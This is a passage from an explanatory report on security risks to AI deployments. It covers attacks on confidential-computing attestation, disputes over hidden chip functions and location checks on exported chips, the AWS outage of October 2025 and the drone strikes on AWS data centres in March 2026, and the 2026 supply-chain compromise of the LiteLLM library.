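Since the hardware will not change for years, the main response has been to check who owns the machine being attested. Every processor has a unique identifier, and an organisation can sign a certificate for each processor it owns, as with Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements. AMD lets registered cloud providers use a special attestation key that ties a report to the provider. Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* applies the idea to several manufacturers' chips and adds about five milliseconds to the check on Intel machines.

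These certificates stop an attacker from passing off a server in a garage as part of a large cloud (a separate section covers checks on a chip's location). They work only if the named organisation guards its machines properly, so they do not help a customer who distrusts that organisation.

DDRop, published in September 2026, made the physical threat worse. Its parts cost $159, and it takes minutes to install. TEE.fail only read memory traffic, whereas DDRop blocks selected writes. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, because the encryption does not check whether data is current. If the processor tries to replace "access allowed" with "access denied" and the write is blocked, it will later read "access allowed" without detecting the error.

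On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to overwrite their own virtual machine's launch measurement with that of a legitimate one. The processor then signed a false report with its genuine key. Checking for stolen keys would not reveal the forgery, and checking an ownership certificate would not either if the operator were the attacker. TDX has an optional mode with stronger integrity protection. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the team read another customer's memory only in the default mode, but the forged measurement works in both.

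Other attacks in 2026 did not require attaching a board to the memory, so the manufacturers cannot call them out of scope. Two came from ETH Zurich and exploit the moment when AMD's security co-processor fills in a table recording who owns each page of memory. In *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026), malicious software misdirects the chip's internal traffic so that the co-processor sets up the system incorrectly. Mior, made public in November, sends the co-processor's writes to a graphics card, which leaves part of the table unprotected. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Mior succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, though the team tested only one processor, with a modified BIOS (the firmware that starts the server). The team also gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one, so AMD's co-processor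 certified it.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Reads protected data on | Forges reports on |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Control of the host's software, board on the memory | Intel, AMD | Intel |
| DDRop | Control of the host's software, board on the memory | Intel, in the default mode | Intel |
| FABRICKED | Control of the host's software | AMD | AMD |
| Mior | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, a device such as a graphics card | AMD | AMD |
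| Skyfall | Control of the hypervisor | AMD | – |

AMD lists firmware against Mior and a processor update against Skyfall, both dated 12 August 2026. Server makers also have to pass on further firmware, which AMD planned to give them in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Customers therefore have to wait for the chip manufacturer, then the server maker, then the cloud provider. Intel also has flaws to fix. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the two companies disclosed more than 200 flaws in November, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software.

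Attestation reports include the firmware version so that customers can refuse machines without the latest fixes, but this information is not always reliable. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors that extracts the secret that the chip uses to derive its attestation keys for each firmware version. An attacker with that secret can sign a report for firmware that the machine is not running.

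### What a valid attestation shows

A valid attestation report proves only that somebody recently signed the measurement with a certified key. To conclude that the customer's software is running in protected memory, one must also assume that the key is still inside the chip, the measurement is genuine, and nobody has interfered with the memory. TEE.fail broke the first of these assumptions, and DDRop and Mior broke the other two.

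The attestation report also does not prove that the customer is connected to the machine it describes. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert the customer's connection to a compromised machine while the customer checks a legitimate one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems include the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

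A valid attestation report is therefore good evidence of protection against other customers and remote intruders, provided that the firmware is current and the customer accepts only processors it knows to be in a guarded building. The report is not enough to justify releasing the key if the adversary is the operator, or a government that can give the operator orders. A company facing such an adversary should run the model on machines in its own custody.

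## Chips: disputes over hidden functions and checks on location

A company that runs a model on its own machines does not have to trust a cloud operator, but it still has to trust everyone who made and delivered the chips. Governments also worry about how chips are made and delivered. China's internet regulator suspects that American AI chips contain hidden functions, and American lawmakers want a way to check that restricted chips have not ended up in China.

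### Where a chip can go wrong on its way to the data centre

Many companies help produce and deliver a processor like those in Saint-Luc's server. NVIDIA designs the circuit, partly from ready-made blocks, and TSMC builds it on silicon wafers. A packaging plant cuts up the wafers and joins each chip to memory from another manufacturer. Other companies mount the result on a board and build the server, which distributors deliver.

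| Stage | How somebody could alter the chip | How counterfeits or diversion could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Design | An insider or a bought-in block adds a hidden function | A thief copies the design |
| Fabrication | Somebody changes the layout before production | A front company orders chips for a banned customer |
| Packaging | Somebody swaps or adds a component | Rejected chips leave the plant and return as good ones |
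| Assembly and distribution | Somebody loads altered firmware or adds a device to the board | A dealer sells used cards as new, or reships them to a banned country |
| Data centre | A technician attaches a device, as in TEE.fail | The owner moves or resells the server |

An alteration at the design stage affects every chip, but few people can make one. Later alterations are easier to make, affect fewer machines and leave more visible traces.

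Diversion is the sale of genuine chips in breach of export rules. Unlike counterfeiting, it does not cheat the buyer. The quantities can be large. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites allegations that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC.

### Why a hidden circuit is harder to find than hidden code

An investigator who suspects a program can copy it, read its instructions and compare its hash with that of a clean version, but a finished circuit can't be hashed. To inspect the circuit, a laboratory has to strip the chip layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. An H200 has about 80 billion transistors, too many for a person to check, but software can compare the photographs with the intended layout. Some changes don't show in ordinary pictures, however. For example, a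 different dose of the impurities that make a transistor work can disable it without changing its outline.

Testing the chip from outside is not much help either. Suppose a hidden circuit activates only when it receives one particular 64-bit number. There are 2^64 such numbers, and a tester who tried a billion per second would need about 585 years to try them all. Hidden software can have an equally obscure trigger, but an investigator can find it by reading the code. A software update can then remove it, whereas a hidden circuit stays until someone replaces the chip.

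How an investigator should check chips for a hidden function depends on who is suspected of adding it. If the factory is suspected, the laboratory can compare finished chips with the designer's files. If the factory had altered 1% of chips, examining 300 at random would find at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If the designer is suspected, one chip would be enough, because every chip would contain the function. But comparing it with the designer's files would not reveal the function, because the files would contain it too. An examiner would have to understand the design well enough to notice a part with no legitimate purpose.

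### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

The H20 is a less powerful processor that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over it, about two weeks after the Trump administration had allowed sales to resume. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips* reports that the regulator was concerned that somebody could track the chips and turn them off remotely, and told NVIDIA to explain the risks and submit supporting material. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty.

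NVIDIA replied the same day that its chips contain no backdoors and do not let anyone access or control them remotely. It later made its case in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, where it also rejected kill switches, which let somebody disable a chip remotely.

Neither side published technical evidence. Yicai Global's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025), which carries the state news agency's text, shows that the regulator relied on unnamed American experts and identified no circuit, command or test. NVIDIA counts independent validation among the marks of good product security, but its post contains no results from any. The post's main historical example is the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. The government had announced that access, so the example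 is an argument against mandating such functions but doesn't show whether the H20 has a secret one.

If its claim were true, the regulator could prove it fairly easily by publishing a command that disables an H20, which any laboratory with the chip could try. NVIDIA has the harder task, because no test can rule out every possible trigger. Its best evidence would come from letting independent engineers study the design files and firmware source code and compare both with chips bought on the open market. Even that would leave some doubt, and NVIDIA has commercial reasons not to show its designs to reviewers whom Beijing would trust.

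A data centre can reduce the risk without settling the dispute. If it blocks and records the chips' outside connections, a remote command should not get through and a tracking signal should show up in the log. These measures would not stop a chip built to switch itself off on a certain date or after too long without a signal.

Chinese authorities acted without proof that the H20 had a backdoor. By 12 August, they had urged a range of companies to avoid the chip, especially for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The advice may have been sensible caution, but China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the advice is not evidence of a backdoor.

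### The Chip Security Act

The suspicion had a basis in American politics. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* reported in spring 2025 that Bill Foster, a congressman who had designed chips as a scientist, planned a bill to track AI chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Blocking startup would have amounted to a kill switch.

The Chip Security Act, which Foster went on to co-sponsor, dropped it. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version in early May 2025, and eight House members followed on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion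 or tampering.

Later versions of the bill are looser. A July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), accepted several methods, including a timed signal to a trusted "landmark" server and a certificate from an American company that it still controlled the chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a further version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. The deadline is now a year, and exported chips need a mechanism that reliably shows whether they have been diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable". The Commerce Department chooses whether that mechanism is software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits.

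Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the text does not require the audits to be random or at short notice, so an owner who knows the date can have the right number of chips in place that day.

The bill has moved quickly since. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Five days later a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) traces part of the text to the Chip Security Act. The House could vote within days. The requirements will become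 law only if both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it, but Congress passes a defence bill almost every year.

Another dispute is whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster says that NVIDIA's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to a request for confirmation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

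NVIDIA's products support Foster's account. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a service that monitors the health and location of a customer's processors. It uses the chips' confidential computing features and estimates location from the delay in reaching NVIDIA's servers, according to the Reuters report summarised in PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the confidential computing capabilities*. NVIDIA says that the service is optional, that customers install the software themselves, and that the chips contain no tracking hardware. An honest owner can use it to keep track of equipment, but smugglers will not install it. The service also shows that a chip can be located without hidden functions, so proof that somebody had located an H20 would not by itself prove that the chip had a backdoor.

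### How a delay limits the distance

The landmark server stands at a known place. It sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number, as it would for an attestation report, and sends it back. Signals in glass fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and this one has to travel both ways. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip is therefore at most

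*d* = 200 × *t* / 2 = 100 × *t* km

away. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,000 km.

Suppose a dealer has permission to sell a chip in Singapore but sends it on to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. Even through a perfectly straight cable, a signal from a landmark server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds to reach the chip and return. A reply after 10 milliseconds would show that the chip was not in Shenzhen.

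The method can't give an exact position, because cables bend, network equipment delays signals and the chip needs time to sign. A signal takes 3 milliseconds to reach a chip 300 km away and return. If signing adds 4 milliseconds and detours add 2, the reply arrives after 9, which shows only that the chip is within 900 km. These delays make the chip seem farther away than it is, so a slow reply is not proof of smuggling. The server should repeat the test and keep the fastest result.

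A smuggler can delay a signal but cannot make it travel faster than light. Radio and laser links through air or space are faster than fibre, carrying signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would use 150 × *t* instead. The 10-millisecond reply then puts the chip within 1,500 km, which still excludes Shenzhen.

The method is much weaker close to a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a server there would have to receive a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to confirm that the chip was still in Vietnam, and signing alone may take longer. Adding servers in other cities helps, since the chip must lie where all their circles overlap, but the same delays still enlarge each circle.

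Someone trying to evade the check would more likely target the signature than the timing. The check shows only that something holding the chip's key is near the server, so if someone extracted the key, a computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. TEE.fail recovered keys of this kind from Intel servers, though not from an NVIDIA processor. An owner can also keep the chip offline or block the check. This becomes risky if a missing response leads to an inspection, but if it has no consequences, the check will catch only careless owners.

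A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent a processor in Malaysia over the internet, and every location check will correctly place the chip in Malaysia. A former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld says the defence bill deals with this separately by requiring licences for remote access to AI chips.

### Deterrent or new weakness?

Supporters of the Act argue that smuggling has grown beyond what inspectors can handle. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) cites a Financial Times report that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of restricted NVIDIA chips into China in three months of 2025. According to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, smugglers usually declare a permitted destination, often in Southeast Asia, and reship the chips from there. GeoComply sells location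 checks, so it has a financial interest, but its reasoning is sound. This method works only while the exporter cannot tell where the chips went, and an automatic check would cover far more chips than inspectors could visit.

Opponents reply that the function would become a target. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location verification could compromise the systems that the chips power, in America and allied countries. NVIDIA compares building in a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* defends the bill, saying that it calls for no satellite tracking, kill switch or geofencing (confining a chip to a set area).

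The defenders are right about the text, and the parking-brake comparison does not fit a function that only signs a number and returns it. An attacker who broke such a function could learn or fake a location but could not stop a hospital's chatbot. The risk grows with the permissions given to the checking software. A program that has full control of the server and accepts outside updates gives attackers a new way in, as NVIDIA's Container Toolkit did. The location records are also sensitive, because a list of where the world's AI chips are would be valuable to a hostile government.

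A harder objection is that once every exported chip has to check in, a future government could require chips without a valid check to stop working. Foster's original plan shows that this idea has support, and foreign buyers are aware of the risk. Suspicion alone hurt the H20's position in China, and a legal requirement to build in location checks would give other governments a stronger reason to be cautious.

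On balance, the case for a narrow location check seems stronger. The check should only answer timed requests, its code should be public, and it should be unable to disable anything. It would not stop a well-funded smuggler who can extract keys, but it would make ordinary reshipping much riskier.

### What a buyer can do

Most attackers don't need to hide a circuit in a chip when altered firmware or a fake card would work. A buyer such as a hospital can take steps against these simpler attacks, although it cannot examine a chip's 80 billion transistors.

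Buying from an authorised distributor removes most of the counterfeit risk, because the manufacturer can trace the delivery. On arrival, the buyer can ask the manufacturer to confirm the serial numbers and can check the chip's signed identity. A fraudster can reprogram a cheap card to display the name of an expensive one, but the card will lack the key needed to pass the identity check. A successful check shows who made the chip but does not rule out tampering with the board around it.

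Firmware signing and secure boot keep altered firmware from running. The manufacturer signs each firmware version with a secret key and permanently stores the matching public key, or its hash, in the chip. At every start, a small program that nobody can rewrite checks the signature on the first piece of firmware and refuses to run it if the check fails. That piece then checks the next, and so on up to the operating system. The chip should also record the lowest version it will accept, since an attacker could otherwise install an old version with a valid signature and a known flaw.

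Secure boot stops a dealer or technician from loading their own firmware. Like any check that relies on signatures, it does not protect against someone who holds the signing key, whether the manufacturer or a thief. In 2022 intruders stole two certificates that NVIDIA had used to sign Windows software, and criminals then signed malware with them. Secure boot also does not check the chip's circuits, although it depends on them.

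Physical inspection covers part of that gap. Staff can open a sample of servers, compare the boards with the manufacturer's photographs and look for added parts. According to OODA Loop's *Nvidia*, Reuters reported in 2025 that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers. NVIDIA denied installing any. An inspection could find such a device, or an interposer like the one in TEE.fail, but not a change inside the chip.

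The remaining protection against that is to avoid depending on one supplier. (Some governments also exclude suppliers by law, which a later section covers.) Saint-Luc's software would make a switch feasible, since vLLM also runs on AMD's processors and Qwen3's weights are not tied to any brand. But a hospital with a single server can't easily justify buying a second one. A second brand would also protect the hospital only from a backdoor in NVIDIA's design, and not necessarily from one added at the foundry, because TSMC makes the leading chips of both NVIDIA and AMD.

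## Losing computing capacity: outages and strikes on data centres

A hospital cannot use a genuine, untampered chip while the building that houses it has no power. Availability matters most in the compute layer because nobody can copy computing capacity in advance. Qwen3's weights take up about 470 gigabytes in 16-bit format, so Saint-Luc can keep a spare copy on one disk, and a developer can do the same with most datasets. But a spare server would cost the hospital another $400,000.

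An attacker on a shared graphics card can crash it, but a fault at the provider can affect thousands of customers at once. In October 2025, a software fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, took about 14 and a half hours to repair. In March 2026, drone strikes on AWS data centres permanently destroyed customers' data.

### The outage of 20 October 2025

AWS groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three physically separate sites called availability zones. The outage began in Northern Virginia, which InfoQ (2025) calls AWS's most popular region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) traces it to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

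Programs find DynamoDB by name. The domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book, translates the name into the numerical addresses of machines that can answer. These machines change constantly, so a program called the Planner keeps writing new address lists, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, put them into effect. AWS runs three copies so that one can fail without harm. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, two of them collided:

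1. Enactor A checked that its list was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer lists, and Enactor B put one of them into effect.
3. Enactor A finally applied its list to DynamoDB's main address without repeating the check, so an old list replaced the new one.
4. Enactor B ran its routine clean-up, which deletes very old lists, and deleted the one that A had just applied.

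DynamoDB's name no longer led to any address. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying a new list, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

The outage lasted nearly 12 hours longer because other systems had fallen behind. EC2, the service that rents out servers, holds a temporary lease on each physical machine and needs DynamoDB to renew it. While DynamoDB was down, leases began to expire, and EC2 cannot start anything on a machine without one. Once DynamoDB was back, so many leases needed renewing that they expired again before the software could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited incoming requests and restarted the lease software, and by 5:28 a.m. every machine had a lease again.

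New servers then started, but a backlog of network settings left many of them without a connection. Load balancers, which spread traffic over several servers, test equipment automatically. The missing connections made these tests fail on healthy equipment, so the load balancers took it out of service.

| Service | Trouble began (Pacific time) | Normal again | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
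| DynamoDB | 11:48 p.m. | 2:40 a.m. | Programs could not connect to the database |
| EC2 | 11:48 p.m. | 1:50 p.m. | New servers failed to start or had no network |
| Load balancers | 5:30 a.m. | 2:09 p.m. | Some connections failed |
| Container services | 11:45 p.m. | 2:20 p.m. | New containers failed to start |

Converge Digest lists more than 75 affected services, including SageMaker, which customers use to train and run AI models. The effect on an AI system depended on its design. EC2 servers that were already running stayed healthy, so a model loaded the evening before could keep handling requests if nothing else in the system needed DynamoDB. A company in New York that switched its servers off overnight to save money would have struggled to restart them in the morning.

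The outage also affected regions whose own equipment was working. For about an hour and a half, customers worldwide could not use ordinary AWS user accounts to run queries in Redshift, AWS's data analysis service, because its software in every region looked up user groups in Northern Virginia. AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but a subsystem there returned invalid data that prevented legitimate customers from opening support cases for almost three hours.

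AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once and to test the recovery of the lease system. These measures address this specific failure, so they may do little against a different one. An outage in the same region four years earlier had also begun with DNS errors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

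### The drone strikes of March 2026

On 1 March 2026, early in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone came down near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. AWS confirmed the strikes the next day (Chan 2026, *Iran’s revenge*, Associated Press). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and in some cases water from fire-fighting did further damage. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of such size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

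Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. If that was the motive, a bank renting space from AWS was at risk because AWS also served the military. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app was among the services that went down, though The Stack reports that the bank blamed regional IT disruption without naming AWS. The American military runs the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS but did not disclose whether the strikes affected it, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers*. Most of the documented disruption was to banking, payments, ride-hailing and deliveries.

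MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), the incident log of a database company whose service runs on AWS, records how the outlook worsened. On 2 March, AWS expected recovery to take at least a day. By 1 April, nothing that MongoDB's customers ran in Bahrain was working, and they could not move it or restore backups there. On 30 April, AWS said repairs would take several months.

On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS will give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Most customers had by then resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Careem, a Dubai ride-hailing and food delivery company, moved overnight and was soon back online, according to Slashdot's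 *Amazon Stuck With Months of Repairs After Drone Strikes On Data Centers*.

### What the contract pays

AWS's *Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement* sets a target of 99.99% availability for customers who spread their EC2 servers over at least two zones. That allows about four and a half minutes of downtime in a 31-day month. If AWS misses the target, the customer can claim a credit against future bills:

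| Availability in the month | Credit |
|---|---|
| 99.0% to just under 99.99% | 10% |
| 95.0% to just under 99.0% | 30% |
| Under 95.0% | 100% |

Under this agreement, a region counts as unavailable only when all of a customer's running servers in two or more zones lose their outside connection. Running servers stayed up during the October outage, so a customer who could not start new ones probably had no claim. If the whole outage had counted, availability for the month would have been about 98%, and a customer with a $10,000 EC2 bill could have claimed $3,000.

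The agreement also excludes events outside AWS's reasonable control. Frank Jennings, a cloud lawyer quoted in Network World's *AWS Middle East outage* (2026), says most cloud contracts have this exclusion and that it usually covers war. Under AWS's general customer agreement, customers are responsible for their own backups, and AWS accepts no liability for the value of their data.

AWS did more than these terms seem to require. It waived the March usage charges for customers in the affected regions, at an estimated cost of $150 million, and was still not billing them at the end of April. The waiver did not compensate customers for lost business or lost data. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2025) advises customers to negotiate remedies beyond credits, though a small customer is unlikely to get them from a supplier that took in $42.2 billion in one quarter of 2026.

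### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose that each of two regions is down a fraction *p* = 0.1% of the time, that their failures are independent, and that either can do all the work. Both are down together *p*² of the time, which is 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.0001%. Now suppose that both rely on one control system, for example to check passwords, and that it fails a fraction *c* = 0.05% of the time. The service is then down for

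1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*²) ≈ *c* + *p*² = 0.0501%

of the time.

| Set-up | Share of time down | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|
| One region | 0.1% | 8.8 hours |
| Two independent regions | 0.0001% | 32 seconds |
| Two regions with a shared control system | 0.0501% | 4.4 hours |
| Three regions with the same control system | 0.0500001% | 4.4 hours |

Adding the third region saves about half a minute of downtime a year, while halving the failures of the control system would save more than two hours. The Redshift fault in October came from a shared dependency of this kind, which customers had little chance of discovering beforehand.

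Regions can also fail together even if they share no software. AWS keeps the zones within a region no more than 100 km apart, which is enough separation to protect against a fire or a power cut but not a war. Drones disabled two of the three Emirati zones and one in Bahrain on the same day. A company that worked in the Emirates and kept its only backup in Bahrain could have lost both its main systems and its backup, despite following the usual advice to use two regions.

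The calculation also assumes that switching between regions takes no time. If the 8.8 hours of downtime come as two outages a year and each switch takes an hour, customers wait two hours a year instead of 32 seconds.

### Safeguards and their cost

The first priority should be keeping backups outside the danger zone. They are cheap compared with processors, and in the Gulf they determined whether an attack caused an interruption or a permanent loss. The main obstacle can be legal. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out that some customers must keep their data inside the country, so they have to risk either a missile strike or a fine for keeping a copy in London or Frankfurt.

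A second region costs much more if it has to be able to take over the work. A company that needs 24 processors could rent 24 in each of two regions and pay for 48. With three regions it could rent 12 in each, or 36 in all, because any two would provide the 24 it needs. With four it could rent 8 in each, or 32 in all. Using more regions is cheaper, but each region must have enough processors to hold the whole model.

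The company could instead wait for an emergency and then rent what it needs, but other customers leaving the same region will be looking for processors too. The head of an AWS partner firm told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce capacity for running AI models already is. Reserving capacity in advance avoids this problem, but the company pays for machines that sit idle. Reserving only enough for a smaller model or for the most urgent users costs less.

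A second supplier protects against a fault in the first supplier's control systems, but a second region from the same supplier may not. Using two suppliers takes more work because each cloud has its own databases, access rules and management tools. Portable software reduces that work. Saint-Luc's combination of vLLM and Qwen3 could run on any cloud with suitable processors, whereas a program written around DynamoDB would need changes first. A customer who rents a closed model can move only to clouds where its owner offers it. The second supplier must also be independent of the first. If a company rents servers from AWS and a database from MongoDB, and MongoDB runs that database on AWS, one strike can stop both.

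Exit clauses matter when the supplier withdraws the service. ANSSI advises customers to check whether their contract lets them take their data elsewhere and whether they could do so in the time available. AWS's standard agreement lets the company end the contract with 30 days' notice and normally gives customers another 30 days to retrieve their data. Moving a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 93 days, which would miss the deadline. At ten gigabits per second, it takes about nine days.

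None of these arrangements is dependable until someone has tested it. AWS's support centre switched regions as planned, but customers still could not access it. Nik Kale, an engineer at Cisco, told Network World that companies should test whether they can keep operating when an entire region disappears. A test takes staff time and may interrupt a working service, but it is much better evidence of resilience than an availability target in a contract. It should include signing in without the lost region.

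### Working without the AI system

ANSSI also recommends planning a "degraded mode of operations without AI systems". This is still easy for Saint-Luc. If the chatbot's server fails, doctors can read the same notes in Epic, as they did before the pilot. They need to know that the chatbot is down, and the hospital needs enough staff for the slower work.

This fallback may weaken with time. ANSSI warns that long and heavy use of AI can leave an organisation unable to replace it with human work when it fails. A hospital that cut staff because the chatbot saved time would still have the records during an outage, but too few people to read them. It can check whether it has enough staff to cope by switching the chatbot off for a planned day and measuring how far the work falls behind.

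## A hijacked software library: LiteLLM in March and October 2026

A hospital can work for a day without its chatbot, but passwords stolen through the chatbot's software can cause harm long after the software is running again. In 2026 attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, the free library that passes requests to the model at Saint-Luc. In March they used a stolen publishing token. LiteLLM's maintainers then rebuilt the release process, but in October attackers used the new process to build and publish another malicious version.

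LiteLLM gives a program one way to call more than 100 language-model services. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* reports over 480 million lifetime downloads. Many organisations run LiteLLM as a proxy, a server through which all their programs reach these services. The proxy stores the organisation's keys, the secret codes that give access to paid accounts, in one database, so an intruder on that server can get the keys to every account behind it (PyTorchKR, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, 2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, calls these the most valuable keys in an AI system. A hospital that runs only its own model has fewer of these keys to lose, but its LiteLLM server may also hold the password to a database of patient conversations.

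### How a Python package reaches a user

LiteLLM's developers write it mostly in the programming language Python. A release goes through four stages:

1. **Source.** The developers keep the source code in a repository, or project folder, on the website GitHub, where anyone can read it.
2. **Build.** An automated pipeline tests the code and turns it into packages that a computer can install.
3. **Registry.** The pipeline uploads the packages to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It also uploads ready-made container images to Docker Hub and to GitHub's own container registry.
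4. **Installation.** A user asks the program pip to install LiteLLM. Pip downloads the newest version from PyPI unless the user has specified another.

Pip also installs every package that the requested one needs, so many people have LiteLLM without having chosen it. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* lists DSPy, Agno, Guardrails and Camel-AI among the packages that depend on it directly. A developer who installed one of these in March, while a malicious version of LiteLLM was available, could have received that version.

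Installed code can also run without anybody starting it. When Python starts, it reads every file in its package folder whose name ends in ".pth". These files are meant to list other folders to search for code, but Python executes any line in them that begins with "import". A malicious package that adds such a file can run its code each time any Python program starts on the machine.

### March: a stolen publishing token

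The first attack reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security tool made by Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. On 19 March a hacking group called TeamPCP used an automated account belonging to Trivy's developers to release a malicious version. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the group also redirected 75 of the 76 version labels on Trivy's add-on for GitHub, so a project that had chosen an old, harmless version by its label could still have received the malicious code.

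LiteLLM's pipeline made the attack easier because it installed the newest version of Trivy without checking its hash. According to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), all steps of the pipeline also shared one environment, which contained permanent credentials for publishing on PyPI and the container registries. The Trivy scanner could therefore read all of these credentials, although it needed none of them.

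A stolen token allowed the attackers to bypass LiteLLM's source code and pipeline. They uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and version 1.82.8 soon after. *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that both versions contained malicious code in the proxy and that the second added a .pth file. The code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and keys to remote servers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

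A programming mistake gave the malware away. It started endless copies of itself until the machine crashed, and Trend Micro argues that nobody would have noticed otherwise. Thirteen users reported the package to PyPI, which then put it in quarantine, meaning that nobody could install it. PyPI's *Incident Report* gives these figures:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 hour 19 minutes |
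| First report to quarantine | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| Upload to quarantine | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Downloads of the malicious versions | Over 119,000 |

From these figures PyPI estimates how many users take whatever version is newest. Users install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute. In 152 minutes that makes

1,700 × 152 ≈ 258,000 installations,

and 119,000 is about 46% of them. PyPI gives a range of 40 to 50% for the share of installations that were "unpinned", meaning that the user had not fixed a version. The estimate assumes that traffic that day matched the weekly average, so it is rough. But even half the true share would be a large audience for any attacker who can publish a new version.

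LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, much shorter than PyPI's figure. At the average rate, users would have installed all versions of LiteLLM combined only about 68,000 times in 40 minutes, but PyPI counted 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions alone. PyPI's figure therefore seems more likely. For users checking their own machines, Dholakia and Jaff sensibly allow a wider margin and ask about anything installed before 16:00 UTC, by which time the packages had been deleted.

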